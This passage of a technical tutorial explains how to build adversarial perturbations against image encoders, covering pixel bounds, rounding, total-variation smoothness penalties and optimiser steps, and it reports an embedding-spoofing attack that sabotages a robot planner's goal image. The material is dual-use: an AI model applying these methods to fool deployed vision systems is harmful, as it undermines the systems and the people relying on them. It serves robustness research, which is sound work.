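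A penalty can also discourage extreme values without forbidding them. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) reconstructed images from their embeddings, starting from random noise. They had no source image on which to centre a budget and only needed to keep the pixels in a natural range. Their α-norm penalty subtracts the image's mean, raises the absolute value of each pixel to the power α = 6 and sums the results. If B is the largest deviation from the mean that still looks natural, typically 128 levels, a pixel that deviates by half of B adds 1/64 as much to the penalty as one that deviates by B, and a pixel that deviates by twice B adds 64 times as much.

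They weighted the penalty so that it would be about 1 if most pixels were at B. This puts it on the same scale as their embedding loss, which they divided by the squared length of the target embedding. One colour channel of a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a single pixel at twice B adds 64/50,176, or about 0.0013. A few pixels can therefore stay far out of range with almost no increase in the penalty. The follow-up paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016), kept the α-norm in its objective alongside a total-variation penalty.

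L-BFGS-B, tanh and clipping after each step all leave every pixel within bounds whenever the optimiser stops. The α-norm does not guarantee this, so its output needs a final clip. Because that clip changes the image, any displacement has to be measured again afterwards. None of the four methods guarantees the best perturbation, because the encoder is non-linear. They also don't produce whole-number pixel values.

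### Bounds for normalised inputs

Most encoders don't take pixel values between 0 and 1 directly. Their preprocessing first subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For red, OpenAI's CLIP code subtracts 0.4815 and divides by 0.2686. This has to be applied to the bounds as well:

| Red channel | Pixel scale | Normalised scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0 | −1.79 |
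| Upper limit | 1 | 1.93 |
| Budget of 8 levels | 0.0314 | 0.117 |

Code that clips the normalised image to between 0 and 1 confines the red channel to levels 123 to 191. Shadows turn grey and highlights turn dull, so the mistake is easy to see in the picture. It is harder to notice a perturbation budget applied in the wrong units. A limit of 0.0314 is 8 levels on the 0-to-1 pixel scale but only 2.1 levels on the normalised scale, so the attack runs with about a quarter of its stated budget and the encoder appears more robust than it is.

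*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) writes the clipping formula with a general minimum and maximum instead of 0 and 255, which suits normalised inputs. CLIP normalises its three channels with different means and standard deviations, so each channel needs its own limits and converted budget. It is simpler to keep δ on the pixel scale and treat normalisation as the first step of the encoder φ. Backpropagation then handles the conversion, and the original bounds apply unchanged.

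### Rounding to 8 bits

An optimiser works with fractional pixel values, but an 8-bit image file stores whole numbers. Rounding changes the perturbation by up to half a level at each pixel, which can undo part of the embedding shift.

Rounding can also make a perturbation exceed its budget. If ε is a whole number of levels, both ends of each pixel's interval are whole numbers, so rounding cannot move a value outside the box. But a budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, and rounding turns a change of 7.65 into one of 8. Truncation, which drops the fraction, biases pixels toward darker values. From a source value of 200, a change of +0.9 disappears, while a change of −0.1 darkens the pixel by a full level.

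Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues estimated how much rounding adds to a perturbation. When changes are large compared with one level, the rounding error at each pixel value is roughly uniform between −½ and ½ a level, so its square averages 1/12 of a squared level. For a 299 × 299 colour image, which has 268,203 values, the error has an L2 norm of about 0.59 on the 0-to-1 scale. A perturbation of 8 levels at every pixel has a norm of about 16, so rounding barely changes it. But their attack changed labels with perturbations whose norm averaged 0.16 before rounding, well below the estimated rounding error.

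The estimate fails for very small steps because rounding erases them. A step with a norm of 0.1, spread over 268,203 values, changes each by only about 0.05 of a level, so every value rounds back to where it started.

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues also tested when to round. They attacked Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images and succeeded on all of them. With 20 steps, the average perturbation norm was 1.44 when they rounded once at the end, 0.41 when they rounded after every step, and 0.35 when they also adjusted the length of each step to allow for rounding. With 100 steps, the norms were 1.43, 0.32 and 0.28. Frequent rounding works better because later steps can correct the rounding errors. These attacks aimed to change labels, and the benefit could be larger or smaller for attacks that shift an embedding.

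Carlini and Wagner repaired the image after rounding by changing one pixel value at a time on the whole-number grid whenever they needed to restore the attack's quality, and this search never failed. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to choose whether to round each value up or down, so 200.4 can become 201 if a higher value helps the attack. An embedding attack can do the same using the gradient of the embedding loss instead of the classifier's.

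### Matching an embedding in a valid 8-bit image

An attack on LeWorldModel shifts an image's embedding toward a target while keeping pixel values to whole numbers within the box constraints. LeWorldModel is a network that predicts how a scene will change so that a planning program can choose actions. Its encoder turns a 224 × 224 image into an embedding of 192 numbers, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result has an embedding close to the goal image's. In the Push-T task, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block to the position shown in the goal image.

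Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, altered the goal image so that its embedding matched that of the same scene with the block in another place. They minimised the squared Euclidean distance to this target in two stages:

1. Starting from a random point within the budget, take 100 sign steps of size ε/10. After each step, clip to the budget and to the range 0 to 255.
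2. Round to whole numbers, then take 20 more sign steps of exactly one level and keep the version with the lowest loss.

With a budget of 4, each of the first 100 steps moves a pixel by 0.4 of a level, so rounding after every step would have cancelled these changes. It would not have cancelled the later steps, which move a pixel by one full level. The whole procedure took about half a second per image on a graphics processor.

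Bhosikar and colleagues reported the share of the squared distance to the target that the attack removed. Squaring makes the results look more impressive. On Push-T at a budget of 4 the share was 86%, which leaves √0.14, or about 37%, of the distance itself. Converted in this way to the ratio that Sabour and colleagues used, where 0 is a perfect match, the results for four simulated tasks are approximately:

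| Budget ε | Cube | Push-T | Reacher | Two-Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

In Two-Room, the attack ended further from the target at a budget of 8 than at 4. The larger box contains every perturbation in the smaller one, so its best perturbation must be at least as good. The optimiser must have failed to find it, perhaps because its step size grows with the budget. A measured displacement is therefore only a lower bound on the displacement a box permits.

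On Push-T, the planner succeeded in 87% of episodes with the original goal image. Perturbing that image to shift the block's encoded position by about 17 pixels lowered success to 62% at a budget of 2, 32% at 4 and 21% at 8. Using a real image of the moved block as the goal gave 18%, so little further reduction was possible. Uniform random noise with the same budget of 8, which differed from the attack only in the pattern of pixel changes, left success at 88%. The noise shifted the embedding by at most 0.42, whereas imitating a moved block required a shift of 7 to 18.

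More distant targets required a wider box. Bhosikar and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the block's position from the embedding, and counted an attack as successful when the estimate was closer to the false position than to the true one. Their abstract gives success rates of 73% to 95% at a budget of 4, but that range excludes a shift of 35 pixels, which succeeded in only 24% of scenes. At a budget of 8, the same shift succeeded in 90% of scenes.

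### Grain inside the box

A box constraint that limits how much each pixel can change allows both a uniform tint and a checkerboard of the same amplitude. If each pixel can change by at most 8 levels, a patch of clear sky at level 200 can become a uniform 208 or a checkerboard of 192s and 208s.

A box limits each pixel separately, so it permits any arrangement of positive and negative changes within those limits. The encoder's gradient determines the arrangement, which is often grainy. A smaller perturbation budget makes the grain fainter, but it reduces a smooth tint by just as much, even though few viewers would have noticed the tint.

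A box constraint can limit each pixel's change according to the texture around it. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) does this for classifier attacks that change only a few pixels. Without such a limit, the altered pixels often have a completely different colour from their surroundings and stand out. In the notation of *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, a pixel with value x must stay between (1 − κσ)x and (1 + κσ)x, where the constant κ sets the overall strength and σ measures local variation in the same colour channel. The new value must also stay within the valid pixel range.

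To find σ, the method computes the standard deviation of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, then does the same vertically. If either is zero, the pixel cannot change. In the patch of sky both are zero, so none of its pixels can change. Along a clean vertical edge, such as the side of a building, the horizontal variation is large but the vertical variation is zero, so the edge pixels cannot change either. Because the rule multiplies by x, dark pixels can change less than bright ones with the same σ, and black pixels cannot change at all.

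Each pixel still has its own interval, so clipping remains an exact projection and L-BFGS-B and tanh work as before. But tighter intervals reduce how far a perturbation can shift the embedding. To first order, a perturbation can change a quantity by at most the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's budget times the size of its gradient entry. If 60% of the pixels are frozen and gradients are about equally large everywhere, the other 40% need 2.5 times the budget to compensate, or 20 levels instead of 8.

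A change of 20 levels may go unnoticed in gravel or foliage, but it may also show, because the budget depends on the roughness of the source image and does not limit the roughness of δ. For example, δ can still be a checkerboard wherever the source has texture.

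## Total variation as a measure of roughness

Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so unlike a box constraint it depends on how the changes are arranged. Let u be any array of pixel values, either a perturbation δ or a whole image. At each pixel, let h be the difference from the next pixel to the right and v the difference from the next pixel down. Three versions are common:

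- Anisotropic TV is the sum of |h| + |v| over all pixels.
- Isotropic TV is the sum of √(h² + v²).
- TV with exponent β is the sum of (h² + v²)^(β/2).

Setting β = 1 gives isotropic TV. With β = 2, the square root disappears and the penalty becomes a sum of squared differences, a quadratic smoothness penalty that papers and code often still call TV. Mahendran and Vedaldi called it TV in 2014 and corrected the name in a footnote two years later. For colour images, they compute the penalty on each channel and add the results.

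The names "isotropic" and "anisotropic" refer to rotation. Getreuer (2012) points out in *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman* that rotating a picture leaves its isotropic TV unchanged but can change its anisotropic TV. A straight edge at 45° has 41% more anisotropic TV than an upright edge of the same length and contrast. On a pixel grid, even isotropic TV is only roughly invariant. When an edge runs along one diagonal, the differences h and v are non-zero at the same pixel and combine to √2 times the contrast. When it runs along the other diagonal, they fall on different pixels and add up to twice the contrast, so mirroring the picture changes its isotropic TV.

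The differences should be between adjacent pixels. Getreuer warns that central differences, which compare the pixel on the left with the pixel on the right, miss structures one pixel wide, even though they seem more symmetrical. In a checkerboard, the pixels on either side of each pixel are equal, so central differences are zero everywhere except at the border, and a penalty built on them would ignore the finest grain.

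### Grain, patches and tints

Three perturbations of a 4 × 4 grey image each change every pixel by 8 levels. The first is a checkerboard of +8 and −8, the second raises the left half by 8 and lowers the right half by 8, and the third raises every pixel by 8. All three have an L-infinity norm of 8 and an L2 norm of √(16 × 64) = 32.

The grid has 12 horizontal and 12 vertical pairs of neighbours. In the checkerboard all 24 pairs differ by 16, which gives an anisotropic TV of 384. In the left-right split only the four pairs across the middle differ, which gives 64.

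| Perturbation | Anisotropic TV | Isotropic TV | Sum of squares (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 384 | 300 | 6,144 |
| Left-right split | 64 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Uniform tint | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TV distinguishes grain from a smooth change, which the two norms cannot do, but a uniform tint scores 0. Even a uniform change of 80 levels, which anyone could see, would score 0 because TV measures only roughness.

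Because TV is summed over the colour channels separately, it also does not measure whether the channels change together. A checkerboard that moves red, green and blue together has the same TV as one that moves green in the opposite direction, although the first looks like grey grain and the second like magenta and green speckle.

A low TV doesn't guarantee a smooth pattern either, because halving a perturbation halves its anisotropic TV. A checkerboard of ±1.33 levels has the same TV as the left-right split at ±8. An optimiser can therefore lower the penalty by making the perturbation fainter, smoother, or both.

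### From denoising to embedding inversion

TV entered image processing as a way to remove noise. Rudin, Fatemi and Osher (1992), in *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms*, proposed what is now called the ROF model. Given a noisy image f, it looks for the image u that minimises

TV(u) + (λ/2)‖u − f‖².

The first term discourages oscillations and the second keeps the result close to the observed image. The problem is convex and has a single solution, so the model is unusually well understood. *On and beyond Total Variation regularisation in imaging* (Pragliola, Calatroni and colleagues, 2021) says it is still a standard benchmark for newer, learned methods.

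Replacing the second term with a distance between embeddings gives a TV-regularised embedding-matching objective. Mahendran and Vedaldi used one in 2014 to find out what information an embedding keeps about an image. They minimised the sum of three terms:

- the squared distance between the reconstruction's embedding and the target embedding, divided by the target's squared length
- the α-norm, which discourages extreme pixel values
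- TV with exponent β, multiplied by its own weight λ.

They wanted a smoothness term because, they noted, earlier work had made images match in a representation by adding high-frequency noise that natural images are very unlikely to contain. Without a penalty, their own optimiser could do the same. When they lowered the TV weight considerably, the reconstructions still matched the target embeddings very accurately but barely resembled natural images.

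Their main experiment inverted each layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs, using β = 2 and three values of λ. They measured the remaining distance to the target as a percentage of the average distance between the embeddings of two test photographs. Four of the twenty layers show the pattern:

| Layer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 5 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
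| Fourth convolution | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| FC7 | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| Class scores | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Multiplying the weight λ by 100 quadrupled the error at the first layer but raised it by only about a third at FC7, probably because early layers record fine detail, which smoothing removes, while later layers discard much of it anyway. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose λ = 0.5 for the first six layers and λ = 50 for the last eight, where they accepted a larger error to get more recognisable pictures.

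At the fourth convolution, the error fell when λ rose from 0.5 to 5. A heavier penalty cannot lower the error of the best solution, so the optimiser must have stopped before reaching that solution at the lower weight. The objective is non-convex because the encoder is, and some smoothing can apparently help the search.

These errors can't be used to estimate how much limiting TV would weaken an adversarial perturbation, because the reconstructions started from noise and could become any image, whereas a perturbed photograph has to stay close to its source. Attacks on face recognition and defences against adversarial examples later used TV on images that did have a source.

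### How the penalty changes a pixel

The gradient of anisotropic TV at each pixel is the number of darker neighbours minus the number of brighter ones. A pixel brighter than all four of its neighbours has a gradient of 4, whether it is brighter by 1 level or by 16. A pixel halfway up an even slope has a gradient of 0.

For the sum of squares, the gradient at a pixel is eight times the difference between that pixel and the average of its neighbours. A pixel 16 levels above its neighbours has a gradient of 128, while a pixel 0.1 above has a gradient of 0.8. Because the gradient shrinks with the difference, small differences remain. With absolute differences, the gradient keeps the same size until neighbouring pixels are equal, so small differences disappear.

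The two penalties also treat edges differently. Suppose neighbouring regions differ by 16 levels. A single step of 16 adds 16 to the sum of absolute differences, and so do four steps of 4. The single step adds 256 to the sum of squares, while the four smaller steps add only 64. The squared penalty therefore favours spreading a change over many pixels, whereas the absolute penalty is the same for a sharp step as for a gradual one.

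*An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis* (Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues, 2009) works through the simplest case, a signal of length 1 that jumps from 0 to 1 at its midpoint. The solution minimises λ times the TV plus the squared distance to this signal. For λ below ½, it equals λ on the left and 1 − λ on the right. With λ = 0.1, the jump runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so it stays just as sharp but loses a fifth of its contrast, even though there was no noise to remove. At λ = ½ and above, the solution is flat.

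An embedding attack balances the TV penalty against the embedding loss instead of fidelity to the original signal. Raising one isolated pixel by 1 level adds 4 to the anisotropic TV, so it lowers the total objective only if it reduces the embedding loss by more than 4λ. Raising a 16 × 16 patch by 1 level adds 64, the length of its border, but the patch has 256 pixels, so the embedding loss only has to fall by more than λ/4 per pixel on average. A large patch therefore remains in the perturbation if the embedding gradient mostly has the same sign across it. If the sign alternates from pixel to pixel, the gains cancel over the patch, and the penalty suppresses the pixel-level variation that could have reduced the loss.

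In two dimensions, the co-area formula, as Chambolle and colleagues state it, gives an image's total variation by adding up, over all brightness levels, the length of the boundary around the region above each level. A flat patch contributes its perimeter times its height in brightness.

TV minimisation therefore favours flat patches with sharp borders. It turns a smooth gradient, such as an evening sky, into visible bands, an artifact known as staircasing. Chambolle and colleagues report that staircasing always occurs in the ROF model when the pixel values are bounded. Their proof doesn't cover a non-convex embedding loss, though TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels in the same way. In a perturbation, staircasing would appear as faint blotches, whose borders could show on smooth skin even where there is no grain.

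Isotropic TV needs one adjustment before gradient descent can use it. Its gradient divides by √(h² + v²), which is zero wherever the image is flat. A perturbation that starts at δ = 0 is flat everywhere, so the gradient is undefined at the first step. The usual remedy is to add a small constant inside the root and sum √(η² + h² + v²) instead. (Papers generally write ε for this constant, which is easily confused with the perturbation budget.)

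If η is 1 level, a difference of 16 adds about 15 to the penalty, but a difference of 0.1 adds only 0.005, so grain much fainter than η is barely penalised. A smaller η penalises fainter grain more, but makes the gradient change more abruptly. Chambolle and colleagues show that the step size in plain gradient descent has to shrink roughly in proportion to η. Anisotropic TV also has a corner at zero, but code can treat the gradient between equal neighbours as 0.

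### Spikes at β = 1 and washed-out edges at β = 2

Mahendran and Vedaldi expected β = 1 to preserve edges, but it filled their reconstructions with isolated bright or dark dots, which they call spikes. The spikes arise partly because many encoders subsample, meaning that they keep values at only some positions. The embedding then constrains the image strongly at scattered points and only weakly elsewhere, where the TV penalty largely determines the pixel values.

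Mahendran and Vedaldi give two reasons why TV with β = 1 interpolates poorly between points whose values the embedding constrains. Along a path between two such points, TV depends only on the total change, so a sudden jump adds no more TV than a gradual slope. In two dimensions, a jump adds its height times the length of its boundary, and the shortest boundary encloses a single pixel. If the embedding requires one point to be 16 levels brighter than its surroundings, raising only that pixel gives an anisotropic TV of 64, while raising a 4 × 4 block around it gives 256.

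The same problem was already known in image interpolation. In *A bi-level view of inpainting*, Chen, Ranftl and Pock (2014) studied a compression method that stores about 5% of an image's pixels and reconstructs the rest. They note that a quadratic penalty oversmooths edges, while exact TV produces piecewise-constant results. They tried the smoothed form with a constant inside the root, but got their largest improvement by penalising squared second differences, which measure how quickly the slope changes.

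Raising β removes the spikes because it penalizes large jumps disproportionately. At β = 2, surrounding the bright point with a gradual slope gives a lower penalty than leaving it isolated. But real edges are also large jumps, so the picture looks washed out. In their 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1.5 also removed the spikes, and that both settings gave blurrier images than β = 1. They used β = 2 by default.

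Values of β below 1 better match the statistics of natural images, which have many tiny differences between neighbouring pixels and a few very large ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi nevertheless advise against them because they make the spikes worse. The statistical argument is also weak for a perturbation δ, because δ isn't a natural image and there is no reason to expect its differences to follow the same distribution.

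Pragliola and colleagues criticize the whole TV family for applying the same formula at every pixel, whether the pixel lies in a texture, on an edge or in a smooth area. No single exponent suits every part of a picture, so content-aware penalties vary the smoothing from place to place.

### Penalising the perturbation or the whole image

An attacker perturbing a source image x can penalise either TV(δ), the roughness of the perturbation, or TV(x + δ), the roughness of the resulting image. The two penalties produce different images. Mahendran and Vedaldi had no source image, so they could only penalise the roughness of the whole reconstruction.

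Suppose the source x is a 4 × 4 patch of gravel whose pixels alternate between 100 and 116, which gives it an anisotropic TV of 384. The effect of adding the ±8 checkerboard δ depends on how it lines up with the patch. If δ raises the pixels at 100 and lowers those at 116, every pixel becomes 108 and TV(x + δ) falls to 0. If it does the reverse, the pixels alternate between 92 and 124 and TV(x + δ) doubles to 768. TV(δ) is 384 in both cases.

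A penalty on the whole image therefore pushes the optimiser to smooth away the photograph's own texture. This happens even at δ = 0, before the embedding loss has caused any change, and the final image may score lower than the original photograph. It could look free of noise but still be visibly altered, with gravel or hair blurred. A penalty on δ doesn't have this effect, because it is lowest when δ is zero or a uniform tint.

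The whole-image penalty also does not penalize some kinds of grain. In a row of pixels at 100, 110, 120 and 130, changes of 0, −4, +4 and 0 give 100, 106, 124 and 130. The values still rise all the way, so the sum of absolute differences remains 30, although the same sum for δ is 16. In flat sky, the same changes would add the full 16. The penalty therefore adapts crudely to the picture, which is arguably useful, but it also favors blurring.

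The two quantities are linked by an inequality:

|TV(x + δ) − TV(x)| ≤ TV(δ).

Chambolle and colleagues prove two properties of TV that limit how much a perturbation δ can change the TV of an image x. TV is convex, so the TV of the average of two images is at most the average of their TVs. It is also homogeneous, so doubling an image doubles its TV. These properties give TV(a + b) ≤ TV(a) + TV(b). Setting a = x and b = δ shows that the perturbation can raise the image's TV by at most TV(δ). Setting a = x + δ and b = −δ shows that the perturbation can lower the image's TV by at most the same amount. In both versions of the gravel example, the TV changes by exactly 384, which is the limit.

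A small TV(δ) thus guarantees that the image's total roughness barely changes, but the total roughness can also stay the same when TV(δ) is large. Chambolle and colleagues compare a sharp step from −1 to 1 with a smooth curve that closely follows it. Each has a TV of about 2, but their difference has a TV of about 4 because it rises and falls around the step. Similarly, swapping the bright and dark pixels in the gravel leaves its TV at 384 while changing every pixel by 16. A perturbed photograph having the same TV as its source is therefore poor evidence that the perturbation is smooth.

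The inequality holds for anisotropic and isotropic TV but not for the sum of squares. When the checkerboard lines up with the gravel, the sum of squares rises from 6,144 to 24,576, an increase of three times the sum of squares of δ. The inequality does hold for the square root of the whole sum.

### Why values of λ cannot be compared

The penalty weight λ converts units of roughness into units of embedding loss, so its value depends on how the code measures both. For example, a checkerboard of ±8 levels on a 224 × 224 colour image has 299,712 pairs of neighbouring values, and the two values in each pair differ by 16 levels. The table shows the penalty for this perturbation under four common conventions, and the λ that would make each penalty add 0.1 to the objective.

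| Convention | Penalty | λ needed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences, summed, pixels 0 to 255 | 4,795,392 | 0.00000002 |
| Absolute differences, summed, pixels 0 to 1 | 18,805 | 0.000005 |
| Absolute differences, averaged over pixel values, pixels 0 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.8 |
| Squared differences, averaged over pixel values, pixels 0 to 1 | 0.0078 | 12.8 |

Rescaling the pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 divides a penalty on absolute differences by 255 and a penalty on squared differences by 65,025. If the code sums the penalty over the image, the same grain gives about four times the total on a 448 × 448 image as on a 224 × 224 image, while the average hardly changes.

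Mahendran and Vedaldi proposed a rule in 2014 for choosing a starting value:

λ ≈ σ^β / (HW(aB)^β).

H and W are the height and width of the image, and B is the same 128-level limit as in the α-norm. The fraction a is the typical difference between neighbouring pixels as a share of B. They suggested 1%, or 1.28 levels. Their optimiser worked on an image scaled down to a length of about 1. The constant σ, the average length of a natural image, converts it back to the pixel scale.

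If neighbours typically differ by aB levels, they differ by aB/σ on the scaled-down image, and the sum over HW pixels is about HW(aB/σ)^β. Multiplying this sum by λ gives 1. Dividing the embedding loss by the target's squared length keeps that term roughly between 0 and 1 near the solution, so the two terms are comparable. Doubling the assumed difference between neighbours halves λ with β = 1 and cuts it to a quarter with β = 2. Doubling both H and W quadruples the number of terms in the sum, but it also doubles σ, because an image's length grows with the square root of its number of pixels. As a result, λ halves with β = 1 and stays the same with β = 2, where the two effects cancel.

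In their 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi built this scaling into the penalty by dividing TV by HWV^β, where V is the typical size of the differences at a pixel. They set V to 80/6.5, or about 12.3 levels, which is nearly ten times the 1.28 levels of their earlier illustration. With β = 2, this changes the penalty by a factor of about 92. They reported that without this kind of normalisation they had to tune the parameters carefully for each type of representation.

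They also moved the adjustable weight from the penalty to the embedding loss and called it C, so a larger C means less smoothing. Denoising papers also differ in where they put the weight. Getreuer's λ multiplies the term that keeps the result close to the noisy image, so raising it reduces smoothing. Chambolle and colleagues' λ multiplies the TV, so raising it increases smoothing.

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the embedding loss, even when the penalty code is identical. A λ that dominates a cosine loss could be negligible beside an unnormalised Euclidean one. Mahendran and Vedaldi normalised their loss, but their preferred weights still differed by a factor of 100 between layers of one network. To reproduce a published setting on another encoder, matching the resulting TV(δ), measured on a stated pixel scale, is safer than copying λ.

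## Joining the constraints and what they cost in displacement

The joint problem puts total variation into the objective and both boxes into the constraints. Let t be the target embedding, for instance that of a guide image. (From here on, g stands for a gradient instead of the guide image.) The attacker solves:

minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − t‖² + λ·TV(δ) subject to max(−ε, −x) ≤ δ ≤ min(ε, 1 − x) at every pixel.

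The bounds are the overlap of the budget box and the valid-range box, written for the perturbation instead of the altered image.

### One projected-gradient iteration

Each iteration combines two directions. The first, g, is the rate at which the embedding loss falls as each pixel value rises, so it is the negative of the loss's gradient. The second, s, is the gradient of TV(δ), which for anisotropic TV is the number of lower neighbours minus the number of higher ones. With step size α, the update is

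δ ← clip(δ + α(g − λs)).

In words:

1. Pass x + δ through the encoder and backpropagate the embedding loss to get g.
2. Compare each entry of δ with its neighbours to get s.
3. Subtract λs from g, multiply the result by α and add it to δ.
4. Clip each entry of δ to its own interval.

Suppose a pixel has a source value of 250 and a current change of +4.8 levels, which is higher than the change at three of its neighbours and lower than at the fourth. Then s = 3 − 1 = 2. If g = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the combined entry is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A step size of 5 adds 0.5 to the change, raising it to 5.3 levels, and clipping lowers it to 5 because the pixel cannot exceed 255.

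When δ = 0, all neighbouring entries are equal and s is zero everywhere, so the penalty has no effect on the first step. It acts only once neighbouring entries differ.

Clipping can also add roughness to the perturbation. Suppose the pixels in a bright patch alternate between 245 and 250, and the perturbation raises them all by 8 levels. This uniform change has a TV of 0, but the pixels at 250 can only rise by 5, so after clipping the changes alternate between 8 and 5. The TV penalty then pushes the optimiser towards a uniform change of 5, which leaves some of the budget unused at the darker pixels.

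### A four-pixel example

The amount by which smoothness reduces displacement is easiest to see if the encoder is roughly linear across the budget. A perturbation's gain, the amount it lowers the embedding loss, is then the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixels. If the budget is the only constraint, the best perturbation is the full sign step ε·sign(g), whose gain is ε times the L1 norm of g (the sum of the absolute values of its entries).

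This toy calculation uses four pixels in a row with g = (3, −1, 2, −2) and a budget of 1. The attacker maximises the gain minus λ·TV.

| Perturbation | Gain | TV | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 8 | 6 | λ is below 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 6 | 2 | λ is between 0.5 and 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | λ is above 2 |

The first two perturbations tie when 8 − 6λ = 6 − 2λ, which gives λ = 0.5. The last two tie when 6 − 2λ = 2, which gives λ = 2.

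The first switch removes two-thirds of the TV and reduces the gain by a quarter. The loss is small because the switch reverses only the second pixel, which has the smallest gradient entry. Removing the remaining third of the TV reduces the gain by another half of its original value. Fading the first pattern to a third of its strength would also lower the TV to 2, but the gain would be only 2.67, compared with 6 after the first switch.

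The constant perturbation stays at full budget however large λ becomes, because its TV is zero. Similar perturbations appear in attacks on real classifiers. Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics*, searched for perturbations with as little TV as possible that still changed an image's classification. On colour photographs, many of the results were a faint tint over the whole image, and the others were confined to one or a few regions.

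Pooladian and colleagues found a median TV of 13.4 for perturbations of 500 ImageNet photographs, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A checkerboard of just ±1 level on a 224 × 224 colour image would have a TV of about 2,350. Classifiers are therefore sensitive to some very smooth changes. But they set no pixel budget in that experiment, and changing a label is easier than matching an embedding.

### Sign steps and their alternatives

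Most attacks with a pixel budget take sign steps, which discard most of the information a smoothness penalty adds. Suppose the embedding loss contributes 0.3 to a pixel's update before the sign is taken, and the penalty contributes −0.2. Their sum is 0.1, so the sign step raises the pixel by the full α, as it would without the penalty. The same happens if the penalty contributes −0.29, but at −0.31 the step lowers the pixel by the full α.

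Sign steps can also recreate grain that the penalty has nearly removed. When the loss and the penalty almost balance, the combined gradient at four neighbouring pixels might be (0.02, −0.01, 0.01, −0.02). With α = 1 level, an ordinary gradient step would barely change the pixels, but a sign step adds (1, −1, 1, −1), so neighbours differ by 2 levels. Smaller steps late in the run make this grain fainter.

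*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) measures how far a step along sign(g) turns away from the gradient g. The cosine of the angle between them is ‖g‖₁ / (√n ‖g‖₂), where n is the number of non-zero entries in g. For the toy gradient this is 8/(2 × 4.24) = 0.94, an angle of 19°. For a long gradient with normally distributed entries it is about 0.80, or 37°. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that with two pixels a sign step can go in only eight directions.

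Both criticisms matter when an attack takes many small steps, or when the best perturbation lies away from the corners of the box, as it often does with a smoothness penalty. They don't apply to a single full-budget step on a linear loss, where the sign of the gradient gives the best perturbation in the box.

Plain gradient steps keep the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, but they have performed worse in practice. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared them with sign steps on an adversarially trained classifier of small images, using a budget of 8 levels and seven steps. Sign steps left 86.9% of pixel values at the edge of the budget, against 59.1% for plain steps. The classifier labelled 43.2% of images correctly after the sign attack and 44.5% after the plain one.

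Yang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to clipping after every step, which discards the size of any update that crosses the boundary. They instead keep an unclipped copy of the perturbation, compute each gradient at the clipped version and add it to the unclipped one. This lowered accuracy to 42.9% with only 70.6% of values at the boundary. The differences are small, and none of these attacks had a smoothness penalty, but the results show that an attack can use the raw gradient instead of its sign without becoming weaker. Raw-gradient steps need a suitable step size, and Yang and colleagues searched values from 1 to beyond 10,000 because gradients with respect to pixels are so small.

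Adam falls between the two. It divides a running average of each pixel's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step both averages contain a single gradient, so every pixel moves by α, as in a sign step. If a pixel's combined entry later alternates in sign, the first average shrinks and so do the steps, which damps the flickering that sign steps cause near a balance. But a pixel with a small, steady entry still moves about as fast as one with a large entry.

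Another option is to smooth the gradient itself. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) does this before normalising the gradient, using the source image to decide where to smooth. The type of normalisation affects how much of the smoothness survives. Dividing a smoothed gradient of (0.4, 0.1, −0.1, −0.4) by its length keeps the gentle slope, while taking its sign gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which has no grain but has a sharp edge in the middle.

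Proximal steps handle the corner in TV where neighbouring values are equal, which can make gradient steps oscillate. In the toy example with λ = 1, the best perturbation is (1, 1, 1, −1). There, s is zero for the second pixel, so a gradient step lowers that pixel's value. The value is then below both neighbours, so s becomes −2 and the next step raises the value again. With a fixed step size, this continues indefinitely.

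Pooladian and colleagues instead take a gradient step on the loss alone, giving some v, and then replace v with the u that minimises

TV(u) + ‖u − v‖²/(2τ),

where τ sets the strength of the smoothing. This is the ROF denoising problem, applied here to the perturbation. In the toy example, with α = 0.25 and τ = αλ, the loss step gives (1.75, 0.75, 1.5, −1.5), denoising gives (1.5, 1.125, 1.125, −1.25), and clipping returns (1, 1, 1, −1). The optimiser stays at the solution.

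Each proximal step requires solving a small optimisation problem. Pooladian and colleagues used an existing solver and 200 iterations per attack. They also cite a theorem that, for a suitable step size, proximal steps never increase the objective and can only converge to stationary points. The theorem assumes a convex penalty and a loss whose gradient changes at a limited rate, and it doesn't guarantee that the stationary point is a good one.

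### Penalties, limits and hinges

With L for the embedding loss, an attacker can control roughness in several ways:

- A penalty minimises L + λ·TV(δ).
- A hard limit minimises L subject to TV(δ) ≤ τ, where τ is now the largest roughness allowed.
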